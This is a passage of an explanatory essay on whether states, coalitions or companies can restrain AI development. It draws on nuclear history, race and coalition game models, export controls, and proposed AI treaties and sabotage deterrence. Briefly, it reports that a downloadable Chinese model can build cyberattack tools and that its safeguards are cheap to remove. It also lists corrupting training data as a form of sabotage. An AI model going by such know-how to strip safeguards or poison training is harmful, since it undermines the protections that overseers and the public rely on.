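A state may also hope to steer a technology by staying ahead in it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. It also had the world's strongest economy and very strict secrecy laws, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

The American lead made the Soviet effort more urgent. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put a small wartime project under a powerful new committee and gave it whatever it needed. The bombing had also revealed the most important secret, that such a weapon worked. Soviet scientists learned much more from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, and their first bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that spying saved them a year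 or two.

The United States also tried to create a bottleneck. In 1944 it set up a trust with Britain to buy as much of the world's uranium as possible, especially from the Belgian Congo. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good ore. But the Soviets found enough uranium in Central Asia, Czechoslovakia and their occupation zone in Germany. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet test.

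The United States probably could not have used its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb programme. Its 1946 offer to place atomic energy under international control, the Baruch Plan, failed. A few Americans favoured threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but the government did not. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. The bomb did not even deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

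The monopoly let the United States decide how to use the first nuclear weapons, which was a terrible power in itself, but it didn't give the country control over who built the next ones. One case can't prove that every lead will end this way, and a larger lead might become lasting supremacy. But this lead lasted only four years, even under unusually good conditions for a state acting alone.

### Why one state's restraint can fail

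If a state tries to slow down a dangerous technology by starting with its own laboratories, less careful rivals may develop it first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this danger in AI development.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

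A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each team weighs two effects of cutting its safety by a small amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, because the team gets *s* on average from its own attempt and *s*(1 − *e*) from a rival's. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut only adds risk, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The effects balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. With two teams, maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, both choose a safety level of one half, and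 the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger here, except that extra teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

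Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities also increases the risk. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks, and a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. Inspection can still help countries in an assurance game, as described earlier, because those inspectors check whether a rival is holding back, not how capable it is.

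The model can also be used to calculate what happens if one team holds back alone. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and a safety level of one half, and one of them switches to complete safety. It now wins only if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than 0.5, so its chance of winning drops from 50 to 12.5 per cent and its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.125. The chance of disaster falls only from 50 to about 44 per cent, because the less careful team wins most of the time.

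The result is much better if the careful team can prove in advance that it has bound itself. The rival no longer has to take such large risks to win, and does best by raising its own safety to about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls to about 12 per cent, and the careful team's payoff rises to 0.33, which is more than it got in the race. But a state has trouble proving that it has bound itself, because its next government can repeal the law and a rival may suspect that a secret laboratory is still at work.

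### How much does the winner take?

This depends on how much worse it is to come second. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a related model in which the prize for winning is large. Investors facing a risky and irreversible choice would normally wait, but in this model the players' fear of coming second makes waiting less valuable. They therefore race as if there were no danger, however large the potential catastrophe.

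*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most tasks, isn't in a country's own interest. The paper accepts that supporters of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that they may overestimate the gains and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In the race model, the disagreement between these papers and supporters of racing is largely about enmity. Halving enmity between two teams who know nothing about capabilities removes the danger completely.

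The race model may also understate the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hurts everyone equally. A state that expected others to suffer most of the harm would take more risks than the model predicts.

A leader may also be able to slow down without losing. If everyone's capability is known, the leading team's safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3 at maximum enmity, but 0.6 at half that enmity, where a lead of 0.5 would allow complete safety. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) is hopeful about the American position, but warns that the country would also need to ensure Chinese restraint. According to Rhodium Group, the AI company Anthropic and many supporters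 of strict controls hold the more demanding view that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down at the same time. Which view is right depends partly on how large the American lead is and how long it would last.

### American power over AI at the end of 2026

The lead is largest in computing power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power its buildings could use, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimate that the site's operating chips have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.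 The estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of the range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

American export controls explain much of this gap. Somala and Bye (2026) calculate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. Huawei's worst shortage is of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese production grows. By then the main limit on Huawei will be shifting to the performance of each chip, where Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to grow.

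Rhodium Group estimates how much more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use:

| American policy | If China's chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies may rent American computing power | 5 times as much | 3 times as much |
| Strict and well-enforced controls | 17 times as much | 5 times as much |

Strict export controls make a huge difference if China's chip industry struggles, but a much smaller one if it succeeds. Decisions in Washington could also make the controls fail. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled compromise between strict and loose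 controls, partly because officials fear Chinese retaliation.

The United States has much less control over finished models. In November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that such a model is much harder to trace than a physical product, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The United States has struggled to control even physical equipment. A House committee warned about the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove their equipment from American networks.

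Airbnb uses a version of a Chinese model for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing one model it had built into a larger system could take six months. A government can put pressure on a foreign seller by threatening to close its own market, but neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything, so there was no sale to block.

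The report's most serious evidence concerns Zhipu, a Chinese company already on an American export blacklist. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu's model was free to download, and removing its safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing power. Holding back the American model therefore delayed the general spread of this ability by only a few months. The delay may still have been useful, because it gave people time to fix vulnerable software. But the case suggests that even when export controls limit a rival's computing power, they do not keep it from getting every dangerous ability.

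The chairmen are Republicans arguing for a stronger American response, and they rely partly on classified briefings that outsiders can't check. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their proposals include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open-weight models. The government could enforce a ban on its own contractors more easily than one on other private companies. An American alternative might reduce dependence on China, but people could download it and strip out its safeguards too.

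Congress also had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI in December 2026, though none had become law. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compare how they would do it:

| Proposal | Main requirement | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
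| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government safety standards before release or use inside the company | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to help officials learn what the companies know. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve, and make developers liable for certain harms their models cause to others. But it had only one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, two months before the next presidential election. But the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

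Any of these laws could have a large effect, because several of the world's leading developers are American companies with offices, bank accounts and data centres that a court can reach. The laws would give American officials far less power over a developer in Beijing. Officials could punish an American company for using that developer's model, but they could not inspect the developer's laboratory or stop it from posting its next model online.

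## When can a coalition decide for the rest?

A coalition of states can oversee a technology in more places than any member could alone, and it can start work without waiting for the whole world. American officials have no right to inspect a laboratory in Beijing, for example, but the American and Chinese governments could agree to inspect each other's laboratories. However, unlike citizens, who must obey their state's laws, states can refuse to join a coalition or leave it later. A lasting coalition therefore needs a *self-enforcing agreement*, one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

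### Why stable coalitions tend to be small

The economist Scott Barrett applied this idea to environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). His later paper *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) uses a model simple enough to work through by hand.

The simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma with *N* identical countries as players. Each country either acts, for example by cutting pollution or holding back a dangerous technology, or does not. Acting costs a country *c* and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of *b*. If *z* countries act, each of them gets *bz* − *c*, and each of the others gets *bz*. No country gains by acting alone, because *b* is less than *c*, but all would be better off if all acted, because *c* is less than *Nb*.

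Suppose *k* countries form a coalition and do whatever is best for them jointly. Each member gets *kb* − *c* if they all act and nothing if none does, so they act only if *kb* is at least *c*. The stable coalition is the smallest one that meets this condition. If a member left, the rest would stop acting, and the leaver would lose the benefit of their efforts. An outsider has no reason to join, because it would gain only *b* and lose *c*.

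With 100 countries, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5, three countries acting together would each lose 0.5, but four would each gain 0.5, so the stable coalition has four members. The other 96 countries gain 4 each without acting. The world's total gain is 4 × 0.5 + 96 × 4 = 386. If all the countries acted, each would gain 96.5 and the total would be 9,650, so the stable coalition achieves only 4 per cent of the possible gain.

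A larger coalition unravels because it can do without any one of its members. In a coalition of five, each member gets 1.5. If one leaves, the other four still gain by acting, so the leaver gets 4. In a coalition of all 100, a member gets 96.5 but could get 99 by leaving. The gain from leaving stays at *c* − *b*, or 2.5, until only four members remain.

The members of a full coalition could threaten to stop acting if anyone left. A country that left would then get nothing instead of 96.5, so the threat would keep every member in if they all believed it. But after a country left, the other 99 would each have to give up 95.5 to punish it, so they would do better not to carry out the threat. Barrett finds that repeated dealings do not raise the limit in this version of the model. Assuming that countries always keep their promises does not help either, because a country that never joins has made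 no promise. He concludes that free-riding limits cooperation more than cheating does.

His bleakest result is that a coalition can be large only when there is little to gain. If acting cost each country 99.5 instead of 3.5, it would be worthwhile only if all 100 acted. All of them would join, but their total gain would be only 50.

Real countries differ, and the exact numbers depend on the assumptions. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* starts from a standard model in which no more than three countries sign. Adding trade in fuel and other goods to the model can make the coalition much larger, but emissions cuts do not grow correspondingly.

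### Changing the incentives

Many treaties take effect only after a set number of countries have ratified them. Suppose the 100 countries sign a treaty that binds nobody until all of them ratify. If one refused, the other 99 could drop the clause and go ahead, getting 95.5 each instead of nothing. The holdout would get 99, more than the 96.5 it would get by ratifying. In the model, countries would believe only a clause that required four members, because three would lose by going ahead.

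Minimum-participation clauses can still help in an assurance game, where countries want to hold back if others do, because a government can ratify without risking being the only one bound. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require, which suggests that the clauses mainly help countries coordinate. But a demanding clause lets a few countries block everyone else. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by all 44 states it names, and it has never taken effect.

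Penalties on outsiders change the payoffs. In the example, a country gains 2.5 by leaving, so any penalty above 2.5 would keep it in. A small coalition would have trouble imposing one, because a country loses little when only a few of its trading partners tax its exports. Suppose each member's tariffs reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.05. The tipping point is then around fifty members. With forty, the penalty is only 2 and the coalition shrinks, while with sixty it is 3 and outsiders join until all 100 countries are in.

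Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, tested this kind of penalty with a model of the world economy divided into 15 regions. Members of his club agree on a minimum domestic price for carbon dioxide emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Taxing only the carbon in imported goods would put much less pressure on non-members. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a carbon tariff would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

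Nordhaus simulated 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. No region joined at any of the carbon prices when the tariff was zero.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% is enough to achieve all the possible gains |
| $25 | 18% | 3% is enough to achieve all the possible gains |
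| $50 | 36% | 5% achieves nearly all the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

In one of his examples, all the other rich countries have joined a club with a price of $25, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Without a tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out, but with a 4 per cent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off. Almost all of the difference comes from trade. As a member, the United States would gain $36.7 billion by taxing imports from countries still outside, and as an outsider it would lose $15.6 billion to other countries' tariffs.

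Because members profit from the tariff, their threat to impose it is easier to believe than a threat to give up on the climate. In this model they don't even have to wait for a tipping point. Nordhaus estimates that the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the only member of a club with a 2 per cent tariff. But he assumes that nobody retaliates, and proposes changing trade law to forbid it. A country that taxed imports from the whole world by itself could hardly count on avoiding retaliation. Retaliation matters less once a club is large. In the example with a 4 per cent tariff, the United States would still be $7.4 billion better off inside the club even if it gained nothing from its own tariffs.

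The simulations also show that the penalty for staying out has to match what members give up. If the club requires a carbon price of $100 a tonne, cutting emissions is so expensive that most regions prefer to pay moderate tariffs, and the average global carbon price ends up lower than if the club had required only $50. A government that expected advanced AI to give it a decisive military advantage would probably not give it up to avoid a 5 per cent tariff.

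### When a few members are enough

In Barrett's example, every country's effort counts equally. A small coalition does much better if only its members can do the dangerous thing. When *N* is 2, both countries gain from joint action if *c* < 2*b*, and the smallest worthwhile coalition includes both. So if only two countries could build a technology, and each preferred mutual restraint to a race, they could make a stable agreement to hold back. The rest of the world would free-ride, but this would do no harm because no other country could build the technology.

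The United States and China are close to this position in AI, but others may catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused as well, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The two countries would therefore gain some time by agreeing to pause, but they would eventually have to bring in other countries or keep them from catching up.

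A coalition can hold others back more easily if the supply of a scarce ingredient is concentrated too. Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of advanced chips. The few countries that control the bottlenecks in making these chips could together limit the supply without the consent of every country that might want them.

### Three plans for restraining AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can restrain one another without a treaty. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that built it could dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage any such project, whichever outcome they expect. They could spy on it, secretly corrupt its training data, attack its cooling or power supply with computer viruses or, as a last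 resort, bomb the data centre. If every state expects sabotage, none will openly try to build superintelligence first.

Hendrycks and his co-authors, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, call this arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats it as a possible default, because fear of sabotage could lead countries to police themselves.

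Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California have drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council. Training runs that take more than 10²⁴ calculations in total would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the treaty would ban training another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones.

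Members would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. The number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without telling anyone. Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips, then sanctions, and eventually action to disrupt their projects.

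In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues propose a coalition of middle powers, countries that cannot win the race to superintelligence themselves. The coalition would use its combined economic and political weight, and perhaps military force, to deter anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. It would become more powerful as more countries joined. This resembles a climate club, but the countries the coalition most needs to influence are also the ones best able to retaliate.

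| Plan | What would restrain developers | How others would check | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened sabotage | Fear of losing the project | Spying, with inspections where rivals allow them | A mistake could start a war |
| Treaty led by the United States and China | Legal limits, backed by sanctions and possible force | Tracking chips, inspecting data centres and interviewing researchers | Neither government wants it yet |
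| Coalition of middle powers | Economic and political pressure from a growing bloc | Mainly intelligence and control of supplies, unless the great powers admit inspectors | Its members depend on the countries they would have to punish |

Deterrence by sabotage is less stable than the nuclear analogy suggests. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and the other side can retaliate afterwards, whereas a dangerous AI project may look from outside like any other data centre, and rivals would have to stop it before it finished. They could easily strike too early or wait too long. Sabotage may also only delay the work. The Stuxnet virus, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention as a precedent, is thought to have wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

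To reduce the risk of war, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states make clear which acts would provoke which responses, put large data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from terrorists. They also argue that nobody could escape the threat of attack by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. But even if every data centre is vulnerable, a government still has to decide that a particular one is worth attacking, knowing that its nuclear-armed rival may hit back.

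Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and because a treaty would be ineffective without verification and enforcement. This is a good argument against a mere pledge but a weaker one against Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which provides for both. The two plans are fairly similar. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, and Scher and colleagues would allow members to disrupt a project when inspections and sanctions fail. The plans differ mainly in whether states agree on the limit beforehand. If they do, an attack on a project that breaks the limit is less likely to look like an attempt to hold a rival back.

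### How countries could check an AI agreement

Inspectors cannot detect a training run from the air as they might a missile silo, because it is only a large calculation, so most proposals focus on chips. Under the draft treaty, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, power consumption and tips from whistleblowers, and officials would track new ones from the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building.

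The limit of 16 chips makes sense because, if each chip performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ calculations. They would reach 10²², where monitoring begins, in about a week. A secret group of 1,600 chips could reach 10²⁴ in a week. At the same price per chip, it would cost about $50 million, which almost any government could afford. Inspectors therefore don't have to find every stray chip, but they must find every hidden site of moderate size.

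Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what people are doing with them. Using an existing model to answer users' questions would be legal, but training a stronger one would not. At first, telling the two apart would probably require continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of this inspection, but methods for checking chips remotely are still at an early stage. Human inspectors might also learn commercial or military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could instead inspect a site's code and commands and report only whether the site was following the rules. This would protect secrets only if both sides trusted the AI, and each would suspect the other of having tampered with it.

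Research is harder to check, because a person can have an idea without any special equipment. The draft treaty relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and on the small number of people with the skills to do the work, probably thousands or tens of thousands. An intelligence agency could track that many people, but an authoritarian government would also want to track scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some danger of authoritarian control, but they think superintelligence would create more, because a handful of people might control it.

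They also acknowledge that verification could fail. A member might run a secret project, or a new method might need far fewer chips. Any member could leave the treaty and quickly start training on the chips it had kept for legal uses. Destroying the chips and the factories would give the other members perhaps a decade's warning, but the world would lose the benefits of present AI. The draft also depends on stopping before anyone trains a dangerous system, because controlling every copy afterwards would be much harder.

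### What the United States and China have agreed

The two leading AI powers are far from such a treaty. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Later that month, President Xi visited Washington, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses President Trump's preferred name for all AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese government confirmed both measures but kept the usual term, "AI".

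The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, set out his hopes for the next round on 10 November. He expected the US and China to share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. A week after the speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what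 would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the summit on 19 November that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day Bessent announced the main result on AI, an agreement between the presidents that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

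Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by late November neither side had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions but is much vaguer. For example, an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in every decision, even with only 36 seconds for each. Other countries would also find it very hard to tell whether a person had approved a weapon's attack, and the weapon's owner could change its software overnight.

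None of these measures limits what either country may build. If an AI system caused a failure that looked like an attack, a quick and honest warning through the incident channel might prevent retaliation. The channel could also help in an assurance game, by giving officials practice in dealing with each other before they have to agree on something harder. But each side decides for itself what to report, and the channel doesn't remove the incentive to press ahead if either side thinks it would gain by doing so while the other held back.

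### Could the companies agree among themselves?

Only about five companies are at the frontier of AI, so they could in principle form a small coalition. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. If the probability rises to one half, its perplexity falls to 2.

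A single number would make an agreement easier to write and check. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. Limiting perplexity would also push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error at tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software or planning an attack without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

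Even with a good measure, each company would have the same reason to free-ride as the countries in Barrett's model, and by doing so might also win customers from its rivals. The companies could publish their test results, but they have no power to inspect a rival that refuses or to fine one that cheats. Their agreement would not bind a Chinese developer that had not joined.

American antitrust law is another obstacle. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, because such agreements usually harm customers. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive,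 Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

The subscribers' claim may fail, since supporting a policy in public is very different from making a secret deal. But the worry behind it is reasonable, because an agreement to delay stronger models could protect the five leading companies from newcomers as well as protecting the public. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. A government could go further and write the limits into law. It could then punish companies that broke them, and officials who answer to voters would decide how strict the limits should be.

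### The people who had no say

A coalition that succeeds in restraining a technology also decides for people outside it. Under the draft AI treaty, two governments would set the limits, and a country that had never accepted them could face sanctions or worse. A researcher in Nigeria or Brazil might be unable to buy chips because of a decision made in Washington and Beijing. These people seem to have a claim to a say, whether that right belongs to everyone subject to a rule or to everyone it affects.

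Letting other states join only partly answers this objection, because joining a treaty is different from helping to write it. The draft by Scher and colleagues aims for worldwide membership, and its executive council could expand to include other states. But it deliberately limits how many governments can change the rules so that the coalition can respond quickly, and Scher and colleagues expect new seats to go to states with significant power or influence over AI. This makes the coalition faster and more coherent but disadvantages the countries with the least power to object. Open membership would be a better answer if every member could at least challenge a decision that harmed it.

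Coalitions can also share the benefits. The draft treaty would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and Nordhaus would excuse the poorest countries from his club's obligations until they reached middle income. However, Nordhaus warns that bargaining over shares can break up a coalition. If three countries split a gain of 300 equally, two of them can vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and the bargaining can continue this way. A fixed rule, such as an exemption below a certain income, avoids reopening the bargain every year and makes it harder for the strongest members to take the benefits back. Compensation still doesn't give countries a vote, which some may value more.

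The strongest reply is that intervention may be necessary. If one country's project could kill people everywhere, its neighbours don't need its consent to stop it, just as the police don't need a drunk driver's consent to take away the keys. Doing nothing wouldn't respect everyone's wishes either, because the few companies and governments building the technology would then decide for the rest. Scher and colleagues make this comparison when they defend the treaty against the charge of authoritarianism.

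The argument from necessity depends on the danger being real, and the coalition would be judging that for itself. Countries that trust neither Washington nor Beijing would want evidence that their own scientists could examine. Necessity also justifies only the restrictions that the danger requires. It could support a ban on anyone training certain models, with a fixed date for reviewing it, but not a ban that exempted the coalition's own members.

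## What have worldwide institutions managed to control?

A worldwide agreement partly addresses the complaint that a few powerful governments decide for everyone else, because every state can help write it and none is bound by it without agreeing to it. Governments have tried to make such agreements on nuclear energy, biological weapons and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, with results ranging from complete failure to near-complete success.

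| Agreement | Who could block it | How others could check compliance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | The United States or the Soviet Union | An international authority would have run the dangerous plants itself | Governments never adopted it |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The United States, Britain or the Soviet Union, which all had to ratify | International inspectors | Nine countries have nuclear weapons |
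| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | The same three countries | No inspections | The Soviet Union cheated for about twenty years |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | The largest users of CFCs, if they refused to ratify | Governments' reports and measurements of the air | CFC production almost ended |

### The offer to give up the bomb

In early 1946, consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government that inspectors alone could not keep nuclear energy peaceful. A reactor built for electricity also makes plutonium, which a government can use in bombs. Their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, would have given a UN agency ownership of the world's uranium and a monopoly on every activity that could lead to a bomb. States would have kept safer work, such as running power stations on fuel from the agency. The agency would also have spread its plants among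 several countries, so that no country would get them all if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the report as relying on openness and cooperation, with no immediate punishment for violators. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American plan, wanted swift and certain punishment instead, possibly including atomic attack. He told the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Under his plan, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could not have used their usual veto to block a punishment.

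The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-offer five days later. Every country would destroy its atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. In December the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so its abstention effectively blocked it.

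Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, argue that the Baruch Plan would have failed for any one of several reasons, including the order of its steps. Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet uranium and let the United States keep its bombs until later. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining leverage was the secrecy of its research and its uranium supplies, and that the plan asked it to give up both first. Starting with American disarmament, as Gromyko proposed, would have exposed the United States instead.

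Inspection created a similar problem. Foreign inspectors would have needed to travel widely in the Soviet Union to be sure it was not secretly building a bomb, and Stalin saw such access as a threat to his country's survival. Neither government much wanted an agreement anyway. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Western Europe with a smaller army, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

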